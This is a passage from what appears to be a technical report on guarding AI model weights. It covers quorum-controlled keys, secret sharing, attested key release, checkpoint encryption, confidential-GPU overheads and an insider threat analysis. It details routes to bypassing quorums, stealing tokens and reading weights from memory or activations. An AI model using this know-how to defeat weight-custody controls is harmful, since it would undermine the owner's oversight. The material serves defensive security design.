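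The key-management company Fortanix comes closer to what a model owner needs. Its documentation recommends a quorum policy that requires several administrators to approve deleting a key or changing its permissions.

The settings of the quorum itself also need protection. Thales' *Quorums*, the documentation for this feature of the French security company's CipherTrust key manager, explains that an administrator could lower the number of voters or change the voter groups and so bypass the requirement. Every quorum in the product is also off until an administrator activates it, and an administrator can deactivate one with a single command. To close these gaps, an owner has to put four further operations under a quorum:

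1. UpdateQuorumProfile, which changes the number of approvals and the voter groups.
2. ManagePolicyAttachment, which covers activating a quorum policy.
3. DeletePolicy, which covers deactivating one.
4. AddUserToGroup, which can add new members to the voter groups.

The thresholds have to match as well. In Thales' sample output, changing a quorum profile takes three approvals from the administrators, but adding a user to their group takes only one. Requesters cannot vote on their own requests, so two dishonest people could add three accounts they control and then win the vote on the profile. The smallest quorum on any path to the key therefore determines how many conspirators an attack needs.

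An approval workflow also does not stop a person who controls the server on which it runs, because they may be able to alter the stored votes or the program that counts them. An HSM quorum moves the check into tamper-resistant hardware. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a service in which each administrator has a private control key, created outside Google's cloud and preferably kept on a physical token. A change goes through three steps:

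1. An administrator proposes an operation, which records a snapshot of the system's current state.
2. The required number of administrators, for example three of five, sign challenges with their control keys.
3. An administrator runs the operation before the proposal expires, 24 hours after its creation.

Google recommends dividing the permissions for these steps between at least two people. The quorum covers operations such as disabling or deleting the HSM instance and replacing a control key. Creating and using cryptographic keys requires no quorum, and developers use them like any other key in Google's KMS. The service therefore protects against one administrator destroying the keys, but ordinary access rules still control who can decrypt with them. An owner who wants an HSM for its quorum feature should check which operations the quorum covers before buying.

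Custodians also need to know what they are approving. If all five see the request on the same web page, an attacker who controls that page can show them a harmless change and submit a different one. Each custodian should compute the hash of the proposed policy on their own device and sign that hash, and the key service should apply a policy only if its hash matches the signed one.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves each organisation to list the operations that need dual authorization, with emphasis on those involving protected models and their keys. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of the draft's five levels for staff. The underlying NIST control advises organisations to consider rotating who serves as approver, which makes collusion harder. For technical enforcement, the draft accepts either an approval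 workflow or split knowledge, in which nobody knows the whole key. The workflow is weaker against the attacker the draft assumes, who would probably attack its server before trying to recruit two employees.

### Splitting the key itself

Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, gives custodians pieces of the key instead of votes. It works because three points determine one curve of the form *f(x) = s + ax + bx²*. The dealer, the machine that splits the key, sets *s* to the key, picks *a* and *b* at random, and gives custodian *i* the value *f(i)*. Any three custodians can reconstruct the curve and compute the key, *f(0) = s*.

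Suppose the secret is 12 and the curve is *f(x) = 12 + 5x + x²*. The calculation is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The five shares are then 1, 9, 2, 14 and 11. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 meet, the standard formula for the value at zero gives

*s = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 27 + 2 = −22*

and −22 is 12 modulo 17. Two custodians learn nothing, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16 there is exactly one curve that passes through it and their two points. For a real 256-bit key, the calculation uses a much larger range of numbers.

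To reconstruct a key split by Shamir sharing, the custodians have to enter their shares into one machine, and whoever controls that machine then has the whole key. The machine that split the key also held all of it. If either machine kept a copy, the quorum no longer protects the key, and the custodians have no way of knowing. Shamir sharing therefore suits a backup of a wrapping key that the owner hopes never to use. It is a poor way to approve routine changes, because the custodians would hand over the key each time instead of permitting one operation.

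Threshold cryptography uses the same shares without putting them together. Suppose that a public key protects the data key, and that unwrapping it means raising a stored number *R* to the power *s*, the private key. Custodian 1 computes *R₁*, which is *R* to the power of their share, and the others do the same with theirs. Anyone can then combine the results:

*R₁³ · R₂⁻³ · R₃ = Rˢ*

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 from the Shamir example are exponents here. With properly chosen large numbers, *R₁* does not reveal custodian 1's share. Whoever combines the results can unwrap one data key but learns nothing useful about the private key, so three custodians must take part again to open the next file. Custodians can also generate the shares jointly, without a dealer.

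People could not do this by hand for hundreds of server restarts, but an owner could give the shares to five key servers with different administrators. Each server would check the attestation evidence against its own copy of the policy and encrypt its partial result for the requesting program, which would combine three of these results inside its TEE. An attacker would then have to change the policy on three servers, so compromising one administrator would not be enough.

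This design has a drawback for data that must stay secret for decades. The standard threshold schemes rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, and threshold versions of ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant alternative, are harder to build and less established. The quantum threat is less urgent for signatures, so signing policies and images is a good first use of threshold cryptography. The key service receives an ordinary signature, so it needs no changes.

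### What three of five achieves

Suppose each of five custodians is reachable 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of compromising each one in a year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three are reachable is

*10·0.9³·0.1² + 5·0.9⁴·0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991*

Using 0.02 and 0.98 in the same formula gives a chance of about 0.008 per cent, or 1 in 13,000, that at least three are compromised. The table compares other quorums.

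| Quorum | Enough custodians reachable | Enough custodians compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.00008% |

Requiring approval from three of five administrators is more secure than relying on one, and enough approvers are more likely to be available, which explains why the arrangement is popular. Requiring only two of five makes approvals easier to gather, but attackers succeed about fifty times as often.

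The assumption of independence rarely holds inside one company. One IT team may manage all five custodians' laptops with one program, and the custodians may all sign in through one identity provider, the service that checks staff logins. If an attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over the laptop-management program, and with it all five laptops, the chance of losing the quorum rises to about 0.51 per cent, roughly 65 times the figure for independent custodians. Raising the threshold to four of five hardly helps, because the attacker gets all five at once.

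Separating the custodians' systems helps much more. If only two of the five use the managed laptops, taking over the management program leaves the attacker one custodian short of a quorum, and the total risk falls to about 0.04 per cent. More generally, no single laptop fleet, identity provider or team of administrators should control enough custodians to form a quorum.

An extra check on approvers can depend on the same system as their sign-in. AWS (2026) now requires approvers for certain backup vaults to enter a six-digit code, which it emails to the address registered for them in IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service. The code stops an attacker who has only a stolen session, but probably not one who can read the company's email or change the registered addresses, because that person could receive every approver's code. Physical tokens with separately created keys, which Google recommends,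 don't depend on email or registered addresses.

Five custodians in one office can all be unavailable at once, such as on a public holiday or during a fire alarm. If they all report to the same manager, that manager may be able to pressure three of them into approving a change. An owner can reduce both risks by choosing custodians from different departments and time zones.

### Emergencies and departing custodians

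An owner needs a way to act when a quorum is unavailable. Setting the approval threshold for each change according to the damage it can do is better than the usual solution, an emergency account with full permissions. Such an account recreates the single administrator the quorum was meant to remove.

| Change | Possible approval rule | Worst result of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a reference value or disable a key | One custodian, with an alert to all the others | An outage |
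| Restore the last approved policy | Two custodians | An outdated image regains access |
| Add a reference value or loosen a condition | Three of five, after a 24-hour wait | Theft of the weights |
| Change the custodians or the threshold | Three of five, after a 24-hour wait | Theft of the weights, later |
| Destroy a wrapping key | Four of five, after a longer wait | Permanent loss of the model |

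Under these rules, one person can respond to a newly discovered flaw at any hour, but nobody can open the weights alone, even in an emergency. The waiting period gives the other custodians time to notice and cancel a fraudulent request. A dishonest custodian could still cause outages by disabling keys. Google avoids this by requiring a quorum to disable an HSM instance, which suits a company more concerned about downtime than theft.

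Emergency arrangements also need an identity system that the attacker does not control. For backup recovery, AWS instructs customers to create a separate organisation, with its own sign-in service and approval team, and to share that team with the accounts that own the vaults. A model owner could do the same for the key service, so that an attacker who took over the main organisation's logins could not approve the recovery.

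At SL5, RAND bars any alternative access to the keys, which rules out emergency access. If the custodians lose their quorum, the owner would lose the model and have to retrain it. An owner who accepts this risk should rehearse the normal procedure often and keep one or two spare custodians.

Google Cloud cannot help a Single-tenant Cloud HSM customer who has lost too many control keys to form a quorum. Administrators need a quorum to refresh the HSM instance, which they must do at least every 120 days, so such a customer eventually loses the use of every key in it. Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* requires at least three quorum members, and at least one more member than the quorum needs if the customer is to recover from a lost control key.

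If one of five custodians leaves and nobody replaces them, the chance of reaching a quorum of three falls from 99.1 to 94.8 per cent. After a second departure it falls to 72.9 per cent, because all three remaining custodians have to be available. Google requires a quorum to replace a control key, so the owner has to replace a departed custodian's key while enough custodians remain to approve the change.

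For votes and tokens, removing a departing custodian means deleting their key from the approved list. Shares of a secret are harder to cancel because the custodian may have kept a copy. The remaining custodians can issue new shares of the same secret by adding a random curve that equals zero at *x = 0*. In the earlier example, adding *2x + 3x²* changes the first three shares from 1, 9 and 2 to 6, 8 and 1, which still give 12. Combining the old first share with the new second and third shares gives 14, so the departed custodian's share no longer works with the new ones. Three old shares would still reveal the secret, so everyone who stays has to destroy their old share.

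### Logs outside the administrators' reach

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. The log should also record every use of the image-signing key and every change to the policy, the reference values, the quorum settings and the list of signing keys. Without those entries, if an attacker approves a reference value or signs an image, the log shows only a normal-looking release. If the KMS administrators can edit the log, an attacker with one of their accounts can delete the entries.

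The key service should immediately send each log entry to a system that has different administrators and accepts new entries but allows no deletions. A hash chain, as in measured boot, makes later alterations detectable, because changing one entry changes every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from the altered entry onwards, so the owner should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the log's administrators cannot reach, such as an auditor's system. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper-evident logging of attestation checks in their SL5 draft.

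Logging alone rarely prevents a theft, because an attacker can edit a policy and obtain a 32-byte data key within seconds. An alert on every policy change is still useful, since copying terabytes of encrypted weights takes longer. If the attacker does not yet have the file, responders who act quickly may block the copying and re-encrypt the weights under a new key.

### Checking the image before approving it

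Custodians who approve a measurement see only a hash. They need a way to check that it matches the code the company reviewed, with nothing added between the review and the finished image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment an extremely fruitful target for a supply-chain attack, because malicious code inserted there ends up in the TEE where the weights are decrypted.

Review by two engineers other than the author makes it harder for one insider to add code that leaks weights. Reviewers can still miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and they do not see changes that the build system makes afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries that the program requires, which leaves less code to review.

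A reproducible build lets people check that an image came from the source code that was reviewed. The same source code always produces exactly the same image, so several people can build it separately and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, usually including compiling the program, assembling the container image and packaging it for the TEE. A timestamp that one of these tools writes into a file is enough to change the final hash. Where exact reproduction is not possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the binary with the source code, which requires more judgement.

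Reproducible builds also strengthen a quorum because each custodian can check a new measurement without relying on the release engineer. The custodian can have the image built on a machine the release team does not control and approve the measurement only if the results match. If the policy accepts any image with the owner's signature, using the signing key should also require a quorum. Otherwise, one engineer who can sign alone could bypass the custodians.

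Separate builds can still share a weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that build tools for Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE technology, were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. If five custodians all use the same tampered compiler, they will build the same malicious image, and comparing their hashes will not reveal the tampering. At least some custodians should get their compilers and libraries from a different source and keep them on machines that the main build team cannot update.

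## Running training and inference on controlled keys

A training run needs keys repeatedly because it reads and writes checkpoints for weeks on machines that fail and restart, whereas an inference server decrypts the weights only once, when it starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to keep a developer from directly accessing its own new model. The developer can harden the training servers, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the plaintext, or it can run the training inside TEEs. Only the TEE option protects the weights from someone with root access to the cluster during the run.

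### Keys from the first step to the final export

A run that starts from random weights has nothing to decrypt, and its needs change as it goes on.

| Stage | What the program does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Creates random weights or loads an earlier model | None, or decryption of that one model |
| Checkpoint | Encrypts its state under a new data key | Creation of data keys under the run's wrapping key |
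| Restart | Loads the latest checkpoint | Decryption under the run's wrapping key |
| Final export | Decrypts the chosen checkpoint, drops the optimizer's state and encrypts the weights for production | Decryption under the run's wrapping key, and creation of data keys under the production wrapping key |
| After the run | Nothing | None, once the owner has removed the run's permissions |

A key service cannot determine from a measurement which stage a program has reached, so an image that both loads checkpoints and trains can decrypt them throughout the run. The broker can limit this access by allowing reads only of the latest approved checkpoint, and only when the scheduler has recorded a restart. The export program should be a separate image because it alone needs access to both wrapping keys.

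Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run for a model with 102 billion weights on 60 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The company counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days. In the main phase, the job saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours, taking roughly 18 seconds each time. Most servers wrote about 26 GB per checkpoint, which one processor core could encrypt in two seconds at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. If the program erases each data key after saving, a data key is in memory for about 0.2 per cent of the run, while the plaintext weights are in memory throughout.

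The state passes from the GPUs to storage through a buffer in the server's main memory. This buffer took up about 48 GB on most of Lablup's machines. It has to be inside the TEE, and the program has to encrypt the data before passing it to the file system. Lablup also found signs that files the operating system had cached in memory remained after one session and were reused in the next. Client-side encryption keeps the cached files unreadable, but a file system that decrypts automatically would leave plaintext in memory after the job ended.

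### Checkpoints that their operators cannot open

A program needs the KMS to unwrap a stored checkpoint's data key before it can read the checkpoint, but it needs only a new data key to write one, so a KMS can treat reading and writing as separate permissions. AWS, for example, calls them Decrypt and GenerateDataKey. A job that has only GenerateDataKey can save checkpoints for months, but it cannot reopen a file once it has erased that file's data key.

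Public-key encryption takes this further, because the job then needs no secret from the KMS at all:

1. The owner creates a key pair, keeps the private key in the KMS or an HSM, and gives the job the public key.
2. For each checkpoint, the job picks a random data key and encrypts its state.
3. It wraps the data key with the public key, stores the result beside the checkpoint and erases the plaintext data key.

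The job can keep saving checkpoints while the KMS is down. The owner should choose ML-KEM for the key pair, for the same reasons as for any stored wrapped key. The job still has to sign its checkpoints, since anyone can encrypt with a public key.

An attacker who gets a job to use their own public wrapping key can decrypt every later checkpoint, bypassing the release policy. The public key therefore belongs in the measured image or in a configuration file signed by the key's custodians, not in an ordinary job setting.

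Operators can do much of their work without reading weights. Lablup describes five organisations that shared one monitoring system for the run and used it to diagnose a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Lablup analysed checkpoint traffic using throughput and queueing figures, not the contents of the files.

Debugging the training itself is harder. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without an error message. They traced one case at Meta to 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion. One of their methods is to train twice on the same data and compare the checkpoints machine by machine. This comparison fails on encrypted files because identical weights encrypted under different data keys produce different ciphertext.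 An owner could approve a small diagnostic program that decrypts both checkpoints inside a TEE and reports only which machine's results differ.

Write-only permission has two limits. Without a TEE, cluster root can read the current weights from the running job's memory, so write-only permission protects only the older copies in storage. Also, a job that cannot decrypt cannot check that its checkpoints will open. It can verify the encrypted data while it still has the data key, but not that the KMS will unwrap that key later. If someone configured the wrong public key, the mistake might go unnoticed until the first restart. Lablup recorded an average of 56 hours between abnormal terminations. A run would write about 25 checkpoints in that time, and none of them could be decrypted. A separate attested program should open the first checkpoint of each run and a sample of later ones.

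### Restarting several thousand servers

Large runs stop often. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day across 4,000 servers. In ordinary synchronous training, each interruption sends every server back to the last checkpoint, so all 4,000 need a key at nearly the same moment.

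Cloud providers limit the rate of KMS requests. AWS has listed a default of 10,000 symmetric operations a second in its smaller regions and more in the largest. Microsoft has listed 2,000 operations every ten seconds (200 a second) for a vault's hardware-protected 2,048-bit RSA keys. Providers revise these quotas, so the figures are a guide to scale.

| | One request per server | One request per job, with local distribution |
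|---|---|---|
| KMS requests per restart | 4,000 | 1 |
| Time at 10,000 requests a second | 0.4 seconds | Negligible |
| Time at 200 requests a second | 20 seconds | Negligible |
| Who checks the other machines' evidence | The owner's verifier | A machine in the job |
| What the owner's log shows | Every machine that got a key | One release, unless the job reports the rest |

Under local distribution, the first server attests to the broker and receives the data key. The other servers send their own evidence and public keys to the first server, which checks the evidence and encrypts the data key with each server's public key. Servers that have the data key can pass it on in the same way. If each one serves 16 others, three rounds reach more than 4,000 machines.

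This turns part of the training job into a key broker. Its image must contain a verifier, which is hard to write correctly, and a current list of reference values. If the list dates from the start of the run, a machine could keep getting keys while running firmware that the owner has since rejected. It is safer to run a few dedicated brokers inside the cluster, each in its own TEE with a small image that does nothing else.

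With 4,000 servers, it is better for each server to make its own key request. Lablup's sessions took an average of 33 minutes to load checkpoints and data, so even a 20-second wait for keys would add only one per cent. The owner can also encrypt each server's file with its own data key without adding requests, because each server requests only the key for the file it loads. A compromised server then exposes only its own share of the checkpoint, whereas a shared data key would let it decrypt the whole model if it could also copy the other files.

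The KMS is probably not the slowest part of a restart, which also requires verifying attestation evidence from 4,000 processors and 32,000 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the start-up time of confidential machines, so an owner should time both on a few hundred servers before relying on them.

At 100,000 GPUs the margin shrinks. Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes at that size, or 80 a day. This figure is rough, since it implies nearly three times as many failures per server as on their smaller job. With 12,500 servers, 80 restarts a day would produce a million key requests. At 200 requests a second, the requests from each restart would take about a minute to clear, so local brokers start to become worthwhile at this size.

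Failed restarts multiply the load on the KMS. Lablup's system retried automatically, typically every 11 minutes, and made 73 attempts across 12 chains of failures, a third of which ended in success. One fault can therefore cause six bursts of key requests. Comparing key releases with the scheduler's record of restarts would avoid the constant alarms caused by flagging every unusual number of releases. Servers should also wait a random few seconds before retrying, so that a slow KMS does not receive all their requests at once.

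A training process that restarts on the same machine does not need to request its key again if a small program in the TEE keeps the key and supplies it locally. The key then stays in memory between failures, and the program has to check which process is asking for it. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering training jobs without changing machines, cites two production studies of how often a restart on the same hardware is enough. It was enough for 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and for 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs.

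Other faults require a GPU reset or a reboot, as did eight of the ten GPU errors that Lablup classified. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU starting in confidential mode negotiates new session secrets with its driver. The machine should therefore check the GPU's attestation evidence again before loading any weights.

Salpekar and colleagues also describe a restart that bypasses the key service. Their system trains 10 to 20 full copies of the model in parallel. When one copy fails, its replacement machines fetch the current state from a healthy copy, which writes the state to main memory and serves it over HTTP. This cut the stall from ten minutes to three at 98,000 GPUs. The state never passes through storage, so no data key protects it and the KMS does not log the transfer. An owner who adopts this method has to make the machines attest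 to each other and encrypt the connection, and should also list the transfer in the inventory of copies.

### What an expiry date on a key can do

A lease is permission that expires unless the program renews it, like the authorisation in the Weight Custody Manifest. The key service rechecks the policy at each renewal, so policy changes also apply to programs that are already running. A server with outdated firmware, for example, fails at its next renewal instead of at its next restart, which may be months away. Leases also limit how long a stolen credential works.

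Weights that a server has already decrypted stay readable after the lease on their data key expires. An inference server needs the key only while it loads the file, and afterwards the plaintext is in GPU memory. The server can then discard the key and serve users for a year. Any useful expiry therefore has to apply to the permission to keep running, as the manifest's expiry does.

Even an approved program that follows the rule may never get to clear its memory. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, and that someone who controls the host can deny service at will. An administrator could suspend the virtual machine before the erasing code runs. The TEE should still keep the administrator from reading the plaintext weights, but they stay in memory until the workload ends and the hardware clears or resets that memory. The owner cannot prove remotely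 that this has happened.

For training, a key lease should outlast a short KMS outage. If the lease expires after an hour and the KMS is down for two, a healthy run stops and loses its work since the last checkpoint. A synchronous job halts even if only one server stops. Renewing after a third of the lease period and allowing several failed attempts gives operators time to react.

### When the key service fails

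A KMS outage may not affect a running job until something has to restart, which is more likely in a larger run. If failures occur at random, the chance of at least one during a one-hour outage is 1 − *e*^(−1/*T*), where *T* is the average number of hours between failures. This gives 1.8 per cent for Lablup's 504 GPUs. With the failure rates from Salpekar and colleagues, it is 32 per cent for 32,000 GPUs and 96 per cent for 100,000.

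| Choice | During an outage | What it costs in security |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Running jobs continue, but nothing can restart | Nothing |
| Cached keys | Machines or local brokers that hold the key can restart work | A removed permission keeps working until the cache expires |
| Second region | Requests go to a copy of the service elsewhere | A second policy and a second set of administrators can open the weights |

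Failing closed suits an archived model or a small research run. For a large production service, caching the key inside a TEE for a few hours is a reasonable compromise if the owner can clear the cache in an emergency. Copies of a wrapping key in different regions may have separate policies. If the owner removes a flawed image from the policy in one region but not the other, that image can still access the weights, and an attacker can force the use of the looser policy by blocking traffic to the stricter region.

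A job that requests a data key from the KMS for each checkpoint can keep saving checkpoints when the KMS is unavailable if it fetches the next few keys in advance or encrypts with a public key. It should never save a checkpoint in plaintext, even for an hour, because people are likely to forget to delete that copy.

Permanently losing a wrapping key is worse than any outage. The owner needs a backup of the key, with control of the backup shared among several custodians, and should test it by restoring the key on a spare HSM and using it to open a real checkpoint. Testing the backup file alone does not show that it contains the right key.

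If operators discover that a wrapping key has been lost while a run is in progress, the run's memory holds the only usable copy of the model. They should leave the job running and have it write a checkpoint under a new wrapping key, with the custodians' signed approval. They may have little time before the job fails. On average, Lablup's cluster would have run for another 56 hours, and a job with 100,000 GPUs would run for another 18 minutes.

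### Quantization, fine-tuning and interpretability jobs

Other jobs need the same weights for shorter periods, and each should have its own identity in the policy. If they all use the training job's permission, the rule has to accept every program that any team uses.

Quantization is the simplest case because the program only reads the full-precision weights and writes a smaller version, with no need for a network connection or interactive user. Its policy entry can allow it to decrypt one approved model and create data keys under the wrapping key for inference. If every tensor has its own data key, as in the format by Zhu and colleagues, the program could also fetch keys a few layers at a time.

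Fine-tuning code changes more often than inference code. If researchers edit it daily, the owner has to approve a new measurement every day or accept any code the researchers sign. A fixed image that takes only data and settings from the researchers avoids this. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapter alone does not reveal the base model, so researchers can be allowed to read it while only the approved image can decrypt the base model.

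Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often with code they write as they go. A fixed list of measurements can't cover this work, so the key has to go to an approved environment that runs their code and limits its output, like the servers RAND suggests. Even an interface that returns only activations, the numbers that pass between layers, can reveal the weights. If a layer computes *y = Wx*, a researcher can collect as many independent inputs as *x* has entries and arrange the inputs and outputs as the columns of matrices *X* and *Y*. Then *Y = WX*, so *W = YX⁻¹*. The data needed is about twice the size of the layer. Limiting output volume can therefore still protect the weights, but a rule that forbids exporting weights is not enough if it permits exporting activations.

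Confidential mode also limits the profiling these teams can do. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler turns off GPU tracing in this mode to keep protected data from leaking through the traces. Engineers can still time host-side work and the whole job. Debug mode restores the details, but under a sound release policy, a machine in that mode can't get the key, so engineers have to profile with a dummy model.

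### What protected inference costs

The most detailed measurements for current hardware come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai. They ran each test twice on a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs, with and without Intel TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode, using the same disks and model files. These protections added almost no overhead to computation on the GPU, but they did add overhead when data or commands crossed a boundary.

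At the boundary between the processor and the GPU, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command that starts GPU work. In one test with the inference program vLLM, generating a token for each of eight users took about 185 commands, so confidential mode raised the time from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Bundling commands removes most of this delay. Larger batches also remove most of it relative to the useful work, which grows while the delay stays fixed.

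Software affects the slowdown from confidential mode more than hardware does. With the standard release of SGLang, another inference program, confidential mode cut a single GPU's output by 34 to 39 per cent. SGLang normally copies finished tokens back to the host while the GPU starts on the next ones, but in confidential mode each copy delayed the next step. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread reduced the loss to below one per cent for a comparable single-GPU service. Asad and Grunseid say the released frameworks do not yet include this change by default.

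The other boundary lies between GPUs, where the link encrypts all traffic. Large transfers lost 11 to 18 per cent of their speed. The benchmark reports a 10 per cent loss for the combined operations that models use, but its figures for the most common one show a 16 per cent loss, from 185 to 156 GB per second. A large model on eight GPUs lost only about 3 per cent of its throughput, because a well-tuned inference service spends little time on this traffic. Splitting each layer over four GPUs instead halved the loss and kept 94 per cent of the speed. The loss was larger for short answers, about 14 per cent at 256 tokens, because most of the traffic occurs while the model processes the prompt.

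Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger performance loss in a public cloud. They tested two smaller models at Mozilla on one GPU of the previous generation. At a fixed request rate, ordinary mode produced 17.7 and 21.1 per cent more tokens than confidential mode, so confidential mode lost 15 and 17 per cent of throughput. Users waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token in confidential mode, and the larger model reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity as a starting point.

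They did not trace the causes, so their result does not show how much performance a better configuration would recover. They also ran with Secure Boot off, so the test measures speed but does not represent a secure installation. For planning, a tuned Blackwell service can reach 3 per cent overhead, and 20 per cent is a sensible allowance for a team that has not tuned its service.

Confidential mode slows loading in every case. Asad and Grunseid measured host-to-GPU transfers at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. In another test, they measured about 10 GB per second in confidential mode. Copying 125 GB of weights to each GPU would therefore take between 13 and 36 seconds instead of 2.4. This delays a restart but has no effect once the weights are loaded.

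### What protected training costs

Training exchanges far more data between GPUs than inference does, because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. On the same Blackwell server, Asad and Grunseid found that steps took 13 per cent longer for a dense model with 41 billion weights and 11 per cent longer for a mixture of experts of similar size. With FP8, an 8-bit number format, the dense model's steps took 24 per cent longer. They attribute all of the slowdown to encrypted traffic, and software cannot remove it.

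An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported much higher overhead for the common method in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs average their gradients. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average as without TEEs, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019.

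They attribute the slowdown to the number of encryption and decryption operations. The GPUs pass the gradients round a ring, and each of *n* GPUs encrypts or decrypts data 4(*n* − 1) times in every exchange. GPT-2 XL needed 142 exchanges per step, so with four GPUs, each performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. Sending fewer, larger pieces cut the slowdown to about three times.

Lee and colleagues had to emulate the protection because NVIDIA had not released drivers for running several GPUs together in confidential mode. They wrote encryption programs for the GPU and checked them against real confidential hardware on a single GPU. The running times agreed to within 16 per cent, but this is only weak evidence about the links between GPUs. The overhead on the Blackwell server, which encrypts those links itself, was a tenth of what even the tuned emulation suggests, so the 2025 figures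 are a useful warning about many small transfers but a poor forecast for current machines.

Neither team ran a job across several servers, and published measurements appear to cover only single-server jobs. Yet every frontier run depends on traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks the usual shortcut for this traffic, in which the network card reads GPU memory directly. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data instead has to travel through the CPUs at both ends, over the slow encrypted path.

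Lablup's servers have one 400-gigabit network link per GPU, which can carry 50 GB per second, but the encrypted path carries only about 10 GB per second. If a training step normally spends a tenth of its time waiting for other servers, that wait would be five times as long and the step would take roughly 40 per cent longer. The slowdown would be smaller for jobs that compute while data is in transit and much larger for jobs that spend more time waiting. The recovery method of Salpekar and colleagues would also need redesigning, because its copies of the model exchange gradients through the blocked shortcut.

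TDISP, a standard for attaching devices directly to a confidential virtual machine, is meant to restore the direct path by bringing the network card inside the protected boundary. Asad and Grunseid describe it as a future direction that their hardware and drivers did not yet support. An owner can estimate the overhead of confidential inference, and of fine-tuning on a single machine, with some confidence. The overhead of a frontier-scale training run is unknown until someone publishes results from a run across many servers, so the owner should measure it on a few dozen connected servers before committing to the design.

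## Testing the design against an insider with root on the cluster

An insider already has some of the access that an outside thief would first have to gain. The table below compares three designs against seven insiders, each acting alone. In every design, the job encrypts its files before writing them to storage, and no plaintext copy exists elsewhere.

- **Storage encryption:** the KMS gives the data key to any account with permission to use it.
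- **Workload identity:** the KMS gives the data key only to a named job. The cluster's scheduling software issues each job a signed token with its name, and the KMS checks the token. No hardware evidence is involved.
- **Attested release with a quorum:** the KMS gives the data key only to an approved program in a TEE, with every GPU in confidential mode. Three of five custodians, none of whom administers the cluster, must approve any change to the rule.

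| Insider | Storage encryption | Workload identity | Attested release with a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | Fails to get the weights: has the files but no key | Fails: has the files but no token | Fails: has the files but no valid evidence |
| Host root | Gets them from the job's memory | Gets them from memory, or with a copied token | Fails while the TEE holds and the policy lists the owner's own processors |
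| Hypervisor administrator | Gets them from the virtual machine's memory | Gets them from memory, or with a copied token | Fails on the same conditions as host root |
| Key policy administrator | Gets them with a copy of the file, by permitting their own account | Gets them with a copy of the file, by permitting their own job | Fails without two other custodians |
| Image signer | Gets them by adding code that copies the weights out | Gets them the same way, under the approved job's name | Fails if custodians check every new image |
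| Researcher with a shell inside the job | Gets them | Gets them | Gets them if the approved image includes the shell |
| Datacentre technician | Fails with a stolen disk; may succeed with a running server | Fails with a stolen disk; may succeed with a running server | Fails with a stolen disk; may succeed with a running server and control of its operating system |

The storage administrator fails everywhere because the files are useless without the key. They can still delete a checkpoint or replace it with an older one, so the loader needs to check signatures and versions. In many small clusters the same person also has root on the servers and so belongs in the next row.

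Under the two simpler designs, the key policy administrator needs only one policy edit and a copy of the encrypted file to steal the weights. If that person has no access to storage, the theft takes two people, even without a quorum. The quorum helps only if it also covers reference values and image signing.

The image signer's attack succeeds under workload identity because a job's name does not identify the code it runs. A release engineer can add a few lines to the inference program, and the scheduler will still issue it the usual token. Attested release detects the change because the altered program has a different measurement, unless the policy accepts every signed image.

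### Why host root defeats a workload identity

Root on the host can read a running job's memory, even with storage encryption and workload identity in place. The KMS log shows one normal key release, and the theft happens afterwards on a machine the KMS does not monitor.

An insider with root on the host can also impersonate the job. Software on the host has to deliver the token to the job, usually as a file or over a local connection, and the insider can read it on the way and present it from their own program to get the data key. Short-lived tokens help little because a key request takes less than a second. Tying the token to the server's security chip stops its use on other machines, but not by the insider's program on the same host.

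A hypervisor administrator works one layer below the virtual machine and can save its whole memory to a file without logging in, so the machine's own logs record nothing. The file contains the weights, any tokens, and the data key if the program has not erased it. On rented servers, this administrator works for the cloud provider.

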